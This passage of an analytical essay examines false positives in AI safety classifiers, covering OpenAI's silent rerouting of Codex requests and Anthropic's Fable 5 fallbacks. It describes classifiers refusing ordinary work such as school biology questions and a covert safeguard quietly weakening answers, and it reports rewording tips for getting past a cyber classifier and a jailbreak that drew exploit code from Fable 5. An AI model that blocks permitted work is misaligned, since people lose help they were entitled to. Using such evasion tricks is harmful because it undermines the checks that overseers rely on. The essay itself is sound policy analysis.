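OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the documentation page on the rerouting, doesn't mention a bug. It says the monitor may occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that OpenAI expects the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It doesn't quantify that portion, or say how many users were affected or how long any wrongful rerouting lasted. Even an exact share of traffic would be hard to interpret without the number of accounts, because a small share could mean one weak answer each for many people or a week of weak answers for a few.

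### How silent fallback misdirects complaints

A person who gets a refusal knows what to complain about, but a rerouted user may blame the wrong model. Suppose a programmer asks GPT-5.3-Codex to repair a login page, the classifier wrongly flags the request as an attack, and GPT-5.2 writes a repair that doesn't work. The programmer clicks thumbs-down or writes on a forum that GPT-5.3-Codex is bad at login pages. If OpenAI's staff file that complaint under the model the programmer selected, they will look for a fault in a model that never received the request. They might even train the next version on more login pages while the classifier keeps flagging requests like this one.

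A search for refusals also misses rerouted requests that GPT-5.2 answers. Sometimes GPT-5.2 does refuse, and *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a programmer's blog post on the problem, describes it as stricter about anything close to security. Such a refusal would look like the model's own decision, although the programmer might have got an answer without the rerouting.

OpenAI's systems recorded which model answered, so its staff could sort every rating and complaint by that model instead of the one the user chose. But they would first have to suspect rerouting, and a complaint that Codex is slow gives them little reason to suspect it.

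User reports are easier to trace to a cause when the symptom is distinctive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an account of problems with the earlier GPT-5-Codex, links reports of answers switching language mid-sentence to a particular bug, which it estimates affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Few other faults produce that symptom, whereas a slow and disappointing answer has many possible causes.

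Once users know that a product may switch models without telling them, they also suspect a switch whenever the answers get worse, sometimes wrongly. In the thread about the launch, one person inferred that OpenAI had been A/B testing different models on its customers. In a later forum post, *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a user who found GPT-5.4 harder to control could not tell whether the model had deteriorated or OpenAI had routed the requests elsewhere. The user who wrote *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?* found smaller models in the usage records and blamed a drop in quality on a secret downgrade. That may be right, but a coding agent could also hand minor tasks to a small model in normal operation. A developer would have to rule out one explanation, rerouting or a worse model, before treating such posts as evidence of the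 other.

### Notices and the feedback command

OpenAI first responded by telling users when it rerouted their requests. When it wrote its documentation page, a test version of the Codex command-line program already displayed these notices, and OpenAI promised them for its other Codex products within days. Companies that use OpenAI's models through the API get a clearer signal. According to OpenAI's API guide, if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, a company may temporarily lose access and its requests return an error code for cyber policy. If an organisation doesn't label its traffic by user, one suspicious customer can cause the whole organisation to lose access. If it does label its traffic, OpenAI may suspend only that customer, after warnings and a human review.

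By April, some Codex users were seeing a banner that warned of multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk and said, "Responses may take longer". Users who read only that would expect a delay and might still blame the model for a worse answer.

The second repair was a command, `/feedback`, that lets users report a false positive from inside Codex. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), the classifier records the thread's ID, which should help staff find the conversation. The command depends on the notices, because nobody reports a rerouting they don't know about. Suppose OpenAI wrongly reroutes 1,000 people and a tenth of those who realise it send a report. If only the 2% who read their logs realise it, OpenAI gets two reports. If a notice tells 80% of the 1,000, it gets 80. A manager watching the number of reports would think the classifier had become 40 times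 worse, when only users' awareness had changed.

Users also learn to avoid the classifier. Vaughan advises programmers to ask for a review of "security weaknesses so we can fix them before release" instead of asking Codex to find vulnerabilities, and to state in a project file that the work is defensive. He also suggests switching to GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model that OpenAI does not treat as High in cybersecurity. Both tactics may lower the flag rate without making the classifier more accurate. An attacker can use the same wording, and a programmer who switches in advance ends up with a weaker model but isn't included in any count of fallbacks.

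### Identity checks and request-level checks

Programmers who do a lot of security work can regain the stronger model through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which OpenAI verifies their identity. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum user says the process involves a government identity document and a selfie video, and complains that paying $2,400 a year was apparently not enough.

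The programme suits professionals who test companies' defences, because a classifier may never distinguish their work from an attack by its content alone. It is a poor remedy for false positives, because nobody decides whether the flag was wrong. Someone who was building an ordinary website can get the model back by proving their identity, but their case then drops out of the complaints and is not counted as a mistake. People who would rather not send a selfie video keep the weaker model.

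OpenAI said that it wanted very few users to need the programme, and planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones "in most cases". In the invented example, that would cut the weaker answers from 483 to three. Request-level checks may also make attacks harder to detect, because OpenAI argues in the system card that serious cyberattacks are campaigns, best judged as a whole, and that an attacker might split one into steps that each look harmless. Users are also less likely to spot a single weak answer in a long session than an afternoon of them, so the notices matter more under this design.

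The change was still incomplete in late April, when Vaughan was still describing restrictions on whole accounts after repeated flags. OpenAI has since removed both models from the versions of Codex included with ChatGPT subscriptions, according to a thread on its developer forum in which KenkoGeek (2026) asked on 2 June for GPT-5.3-Codex to come back.

### The July update that OpenAI rolled back

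Codex has a separate safeguard called auto-review, or Guardian, in which another model checks the agent's proposed actions. According to Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an update on 9 July 2026 gave the reviewer new instructions, and it began to misclassify ordinary code pushes as data theft. A push uploads a programmer's changes to a shared copy of the project, and most programmers do it every day.

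Vaughan quotes OpenAI's release note of 13 July, which describes restoring the previous review policy after "rolling back a prompting regression". This supports his claim that OpenAI had made the reviewer's instructions worse and undid the change within four days. The detail about pushes is plausible but unconfirmed. The quoted note doesn't mention them, and Vaughan instead cites the notes for the 9 July version, which is an odd place for OpenAI to record a fault discovered after release.

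If he is right, the fault was much easier to diagnose than the February rerouting. A programmer whose push fails knows which action the reviewer stopped and when, and many people would have had the same problem just after installing the same update.

False alarms of this kind can also lead people to turn a safeguard off. On 16 July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux's team found that this happened most often when people gave Codex full access to their computer without its protections, including auto-review. A programmer who had turned off auto-review in annoyance would have been more exposed to this fault.

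### What checked reports and appeals can measure

Sottiaux's handful of reports was enough to find a cause, but not to show how common the deletions were. Vaughan counts at least ten substantive reports of false positives on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026. One came from a user tidying up a program's interface, who had asked for nothing related to security, and another from someone preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. These reports are also far too few to estimate a rate, but they point to kinds of work that OpenAI could add to the classifier's tests.

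OpenAI staff replied to one report that it would help them tune the classifier. Vaughan writes that an OpenAI engineer confirmed that reports feed directly into the training signal. Unless someone checks them first, reports have the same weakness as thumbs ratings, because an attacker can file one as easily as a web designer can.

Before the launch, OpenAI had testers look for the opposite error, harmful content that the monitor failed to block. It counted a report only if two experts agreed with it. The testers spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports, of which 132 were confirmed. Since fewer than half of the recruited testers' reports were right, OpenAI can't assume that most customers' reports of false positives are. Checking those reports in a similar way would give it a count of confirmed mistakes, and the true number would be at least that high.

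Account appeals provide a check on the original decision if a person reviews them. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a subscriber asked OpenAI for a human review and for the request that had triggered the warning, because the email had not identified it. Without knowing which request it was, a user can only insist that they did nothing wrong, which gives the reviewer no information beyond what is already in the logs.

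The number of successful appeals can also misrepresent the error rate. Suppose a company restricts 10,000 accounts, 1,500 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly restricted users, 300 appeal, as do 200 users who were correctly restricted. If reviewers decide every case correctly, they reverse 300 restrictions, which is 60% of appeals and 3% of all restrictions. The company could honestly publish either percentage, but neither is close to the true error rate of 15%. To estimate that rate, its reviewers would have to examine a random sample of restricted accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

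## Why Claude Fable 5 launched with many false positives

The Codex users whom OpenAI rerouted to a weaker model in February 2026 had to find out for themselves. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, also sent many harmless requests to a weaker model, but Anthropic said so on launch day and, with one exception, told users each time it happened. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of that model's skill at hacking and biology. Fable 5 is the public version, with safety classifiers meant to prevent people from using those skills.

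In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Claude Fable 5's classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Biology got the strictest treatment. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked. It said it had known this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but had chosen to block the queries rather than hold the model back for "weeks or months".

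### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered a narrow range of questions about weapons. Anthropic said it no longer relied on them because it had become more worried about well-funded groups using its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

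In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on their safety tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

A classifier can't easily separate harmful biology from useful biology by reading a request. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that step looks much the same whether it comes from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic calls such requests dual-use and meant to block them. It also blocked questions it had no objection to, such as how to understand a blood test, because it had not yet taught the classifier to tell them apart from the dangerous ones.

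### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explains the same choice for cybersecurity. The classifier is supposed to block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers carry out. Because the classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic also blocks a safety margin of probably harmless requests, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

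Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 80 | 100 |
| Ordinary margin | 95 | 600 |
| Large margin | 99 | 2,500 |

The ordinary margin stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 500 more harmless ones, or about 33 for each harmful request stopped. Widening the margin stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 1,900 harmless ones, or 475 for each harmful request stopped. The wider margin may still be worthwhile if one of those four requests would have led to an attack on a hospital, but it isn't if all four people could have got the same help from a weaker model without the filter.

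The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get the user only a little past the point where the classifier would normally stop them. With a wide margin, that user reaches material that is very unlikely to be harmful, and the dangerous requests stay blocked.

A broad classifier is also quicker to build than a precise one, because a precise one has to learn many fine distinctions. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would improve precision afterwards.

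### What "under 5% of sessions" counted

Anthropic's main figure for the effect of this policy was that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It restated this in the launch post as more than 95% of sessions involving no fallback. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, notes that the company counted sessions, not requests.

A company could truthfully publish very different percentages for the same flags, depending on what it counts. Suppose people hold 1,000 conversations of 100 requests each, and a classifier flags one request in each of 50 conversations. The session rate is 5%, but only 50 of the 100,000 requests were flagged, which is 0.05%. Neither figure measures how many answers were weaker. In Anthropic's apps, the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation after a fallback. If the flags come halfway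 through on average, Opus writes about 2,500 of the answers, or 2.5%.

Anthropic's session rate is more useful here than a per-request rate would be, because one flag can affect a whole conversation. But it includes both warranted and wrongful fallbacks, so it is not a false-positive rate.

Two much smaller percentages are easy to confuse with it. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of queries comes from the shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, an older model with a narrower classifier. The figure of 0.03% of traffic in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) covers only one of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted help with building advanced AI models.

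The 5% rate was also low largely because few of Claude's users were asking about biology or chemistry, more than because of how the classifier performed. Most requests about those subjects fell back. If that means that more than half of the sessions containing such a request fell back, those sessions must have made up less than 10% of the total, or the overall rate would have passed 5%.

On launch day Anthropic had only "early data", which it did not describe, so it is also unclear whose sessions it counted. The launch post quotes results from early customers in payments, software and finance. If the data came mainly from companies like these, it would have included few biologists.

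### How an average hides the people who pay

Suppose 1% of a product's users work in a field its classifier covers. They send 1% of all requests, and the classifier blocks 60% of theirs. This adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall block rate (0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006). If the product has 100,000 users who send 100 requests each, that is 60,000 blocked requests. A classifier that made isolated mistakes across the whole user base could block the same number.

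| | Users affected | Blocked requests per affected user | Overall block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated mistakes | 60,000 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Concentrated in one field | 1,000 | 60 | 0.6% |

A person who loses one request in 100 rewords it and forgets about it, but someone who loses 60 can't use the product for work. A manager who looks only at the overall rate can't tell which of these is happening.

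Some of the first complaints about Fable 5 came from people in the second group. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a report by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. He said that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session. In his example, he had typed only "hello!"

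Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. That might explain why Famulare, a disease modeller, had so much trouble with a greeting, but the cause is uncertain because he said his example contained no code repository material or tool calls.

Other users had trouble with simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade but worked soon afterwards. The day after launch, Claburn's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. These stories show that false positives happened, but not how common they were.

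### A test with exam questions

A pseudonymous author measured false positives more systematically in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated write-up of a test conducted through Claude Code. The author took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Anthropic had used on its classifiers in 2025, and told Fable 5 to reply with only a letter. Opus 4.8 answered the same questions as a control.

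| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

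One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked how long muscles take to replenish an energy store after hard exercise. Neither answer could help anyone make a weapon. The narrower 2025 classifiers had flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, while Fable 5's classifiers flagged 60% of this small sample.

The overall block rate of 36% (43 of 120 questions) depends on the author's choice of subjects, and would have been lower with more philosophy and less biology. The rates for each subject are more informative, although 15 questions is a small sample. A true block rate of about 80% in high-school biology could still produce 15 blocks out of 15. The author stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten.

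Exam questions are not real traffic either. The author used the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random selection, and warns that Anthropic could change the classifier at any time. The test does show that all the blocks in this sample fell on four science subjects, and that the classifier barely distinguished a school lesson from specialist research.

When the author's scripts were blocked, they received an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy, instead of the gentle fallback the company had described. The author warns that when several AI agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job.

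Outside organisations that test AI models ran into the same filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on their difficulties, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, or 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. If the higher score leaves out the refused questions, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the test. Readers comparing models by the higher score would not know that a chemist might never get those answers.

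Anthropic's system card reported very low rates of over-refusal in offline tests, but those tests covered other areas, such as the company's Usage Policy, users' wellbeing and political bias. A model can pass them while a classifier in front of it blocks harmless questions, such as one about giraffes.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which weakened its answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic did not tell users when this happened, but it disclosed the safeguard in the system card, where critics found it within hours.

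A weakened answer was not a fallback, so a session containing one would presumably have counted among the unaffected 95%. Goldman reports Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic expected that traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the restriction would have affected 30% of their requests. Large AI companies probably send more than that, so the affected share would be lower, but still far above 0.03%.

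Researchers objected. Nathan Lambert, who had defended parts of OpenAI's conduct over the sycophantic update, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhanded way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the limits would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic reversed the secrecy within two days and apologised. Its developer account on X explained the original choice in a statement that frb1 copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. People can test a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the fallback stops, so it has to be broader than an invisible one to resist this testing. Anthropic said that the hidden version had therefore produced very few false positives, and that the visible one would produce more until the classifiers improved.

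The argument is plausible, but outsiders could not check the claim about false positives because people who got a weakened answer had no reason to report it. The Codex rerouting had the same problem. Users benefit from being able to see mistakes, even if there are more of them. One developer who replied to the announcement said silent switches had made it impossible to compare models in tests, and that users could now filter results by the model that actually answered.

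In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic kept the category, and flagged requests now fell back to Opus 4.8.

### How users could report a wrong fallback

In the same statement, Anthropic asked users to help tune the classifiers by clicking thumbs-down on a fallback in Claude.ai, running a feedback command in Claude Code, or filling in an appeal form for API requests.

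This thumbs-down is more useful than an ordinary one because it is attached to a particular classifier decision. Staff don't have to guess whether the user disliked the refusal, the tone or a factual error. Like other feedback, though, it can come from attackers, and it misses people who have stopped using Fable 5. If biologists left after a week of fallbacks, their departure would also lower the fallback rate.

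Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers, saying this would help it detect new attacks and reduce false positives. With the stored requests, staff could in principle examine wrong flags on professional work, which the published Clio studies left out. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some organisations that test models withheld their private test questions because of the new policy.

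### Export controls and the July classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and had reached only the safety margin. It said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but others can repeat the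 comparison.

Anthropic nevertheless worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique, and said the classifier succeeded in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

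On Anthropic's own account, programmers faced more refusals so that the company could block a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic could reasonably reply that, in the circumstances, the alternative was no Fable 5 for anyone. But the extra refusals resulted from a political dispute over one report, and no measurement of harm in real traffic would have led Anthropic to add them.

The new errors also affected different people. App-building was the largest category in Anthropic's 2024 Clio study, so a small rise in wrong flags on code can affect more people than a near-total block on biology, although each person loses less.

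### The August retraining

On 6 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in its own products. It announced the next day that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing.

Anthropic said it rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. It used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The company expected users to see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors to get more help with clinical tasks.

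The 85% cut covers all biology fallbacks, not only false positives. If Fable 5 had 1,000 biology fallbacks before the change, it would have about 150 afterward. Those 150 could all be dual-use requests that Anthropic still wants to block, or half of them could be harmless questions from students. Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks before or after the change, or how many harmful requests the new classifier misses.

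The figure also doesn't apply to fallbacks on other subjects. The effect on the total depends on how much of it was biology:

fall in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of all fallbacks

The total would drop by about 43% if biology accounted for half of all fallbacks, and by 68% if it accounted for four-fifths. A programmer whose debugging requests kept triggering the July classifier would have noticed no improvement.

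Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules and part from better detection. At launch, Anthropic's rules in effect treated nearly all of biology as suspect. By August, they required the classifier to separate dual-use research from everything else, a harder task that results in far fewer flagged requests. Comparing fallback rates can't show how much each change contributed. To measure that, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same requests, labelled under the new rules.

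Anthropic had meanwhile changed the fallback model for biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If Opus 5 gives better answers, each remaining false positive harms the user less, but counting fallbacks would not measure that improvement.

### Whether Anthropic should have waited

Anthropic's best argument for launching early is that it gave other users a stronger model sooner and left biologists with roughly what they would have had anyway. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until the better classifier was ready, a biologist would have used Opus 4.8 through June and July. With the early launch, a biologist who asked Fable 5 usually got Opus 4.8. The retrained classifier arrived 58 days after the launch, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of those days, so other users gained about 39 days with the model.

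On this view, the false positives did most people little harm compared with a delayed launch. But this is true only if the fallback works. By default, Anthropic's API returned a block with no answer, and developers had to set up the fallback themselves. The scripts in the exam-question test got errors. Even in the apps, a user complained of having to stop Opus, go back to the menu, select Fable 5 again and retry. People who could have stayed with Opus 4.8 lost time that a delayed launch would have spared them.

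The argument is also weak for professional biologists. Anthropic did not expect Fable 5 to help them much, because the company meant to block dual-use research. In June, it promised a programme to give a small number of researchers access without the biology safeguards. It could have reduced the burden concentrated on biologists by opening such a programme widely on launch day, though verifying that applicants are legitimate scientists also takes time.

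Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Goldman that the company had known the safeguards would block some harmless requests but had wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. The same company therefore both gained from an early launch and decided how much inconvenience was acceptable, using figures only it could see, though that doesn't make the trade-off wrong.

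It is also unclear whether the launch helped Anthropic improve the classifier any faster. Real users supply examples that no test set contains, and Anthropic asked for their reports. But in its account of the August retraining, Anthropic credits rewritten rules and expert comments, which it could have had without a public launch, and mentions user feedback only to ask for more.

On balance, the early launch was reasonable for people using the apps but bad for developers whose software stopped when a request was blocked. The case for launching early would be stronger if Anthropic had published what share of blocked requests were harmless, since it says it knew before launch that the share would be high.

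### Fable 5.1 and the two meanings of "false positive"

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, along with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), presented the safeguard changes as part of an effort to address customers' concerns.

Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the classifiers were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

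Anthropic may have reported a wider safety margin and fewer false positives because it changed its definition of a false positive. In the September system card, it defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Harmless requests in the safety margin might not count, because Anthropic intends the classifier to block them. In August, it had described requests in the margin as false positives. Suppose a classifier blocks 300 harmless requests by mistake and 700 on purpose, and the next version blocks 200 by mistake and 900 on purpose. False positives would fall by a third under the September definition and rise by a tenth under the August one. Anthropic may have reduced both mistaken and intentional blocks of harmless requests, but the claim in the system card isn't enough to show this.

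A rule change in Fable 5.1 clearly helped users by letting anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, much the same work that the Amazon researchers had managed to get Fable 5 to do in June. If the July classifier refused a programmer's request for this work, the refusal was warranted under the rules at the time, but refusing the same request in September would be wrongful.

The main change for scientists was that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gave vetted professionals looser biology safeguards. Anthropic planned to do the same for cybersecurity with Mythos 5.1. Like OpenAI's identity checks for Codex, the program removes the worst-affected users from ordinary traffic, so the measured fallback rate can drop even if the classifier treats unverified biologists exactly as before.

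As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the help page for the two Fable models, still advised against using them for professional biology or drug development. It also told people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates. Flagged biology requests fell back to Opus 5, while flagged requests about offensive hacking fell back to the older Opus 4.8, so a wrong flag could disrupt a security engineer's work more than a biologist's.

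The same page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, though over the summer the classifier had blocked questions about giraffes. The retraining probably accounts for much of that change. But the rate excludes blocked requests for ordinary virology research that falls under the dual-use rule, because Anthropic intends to block that work.
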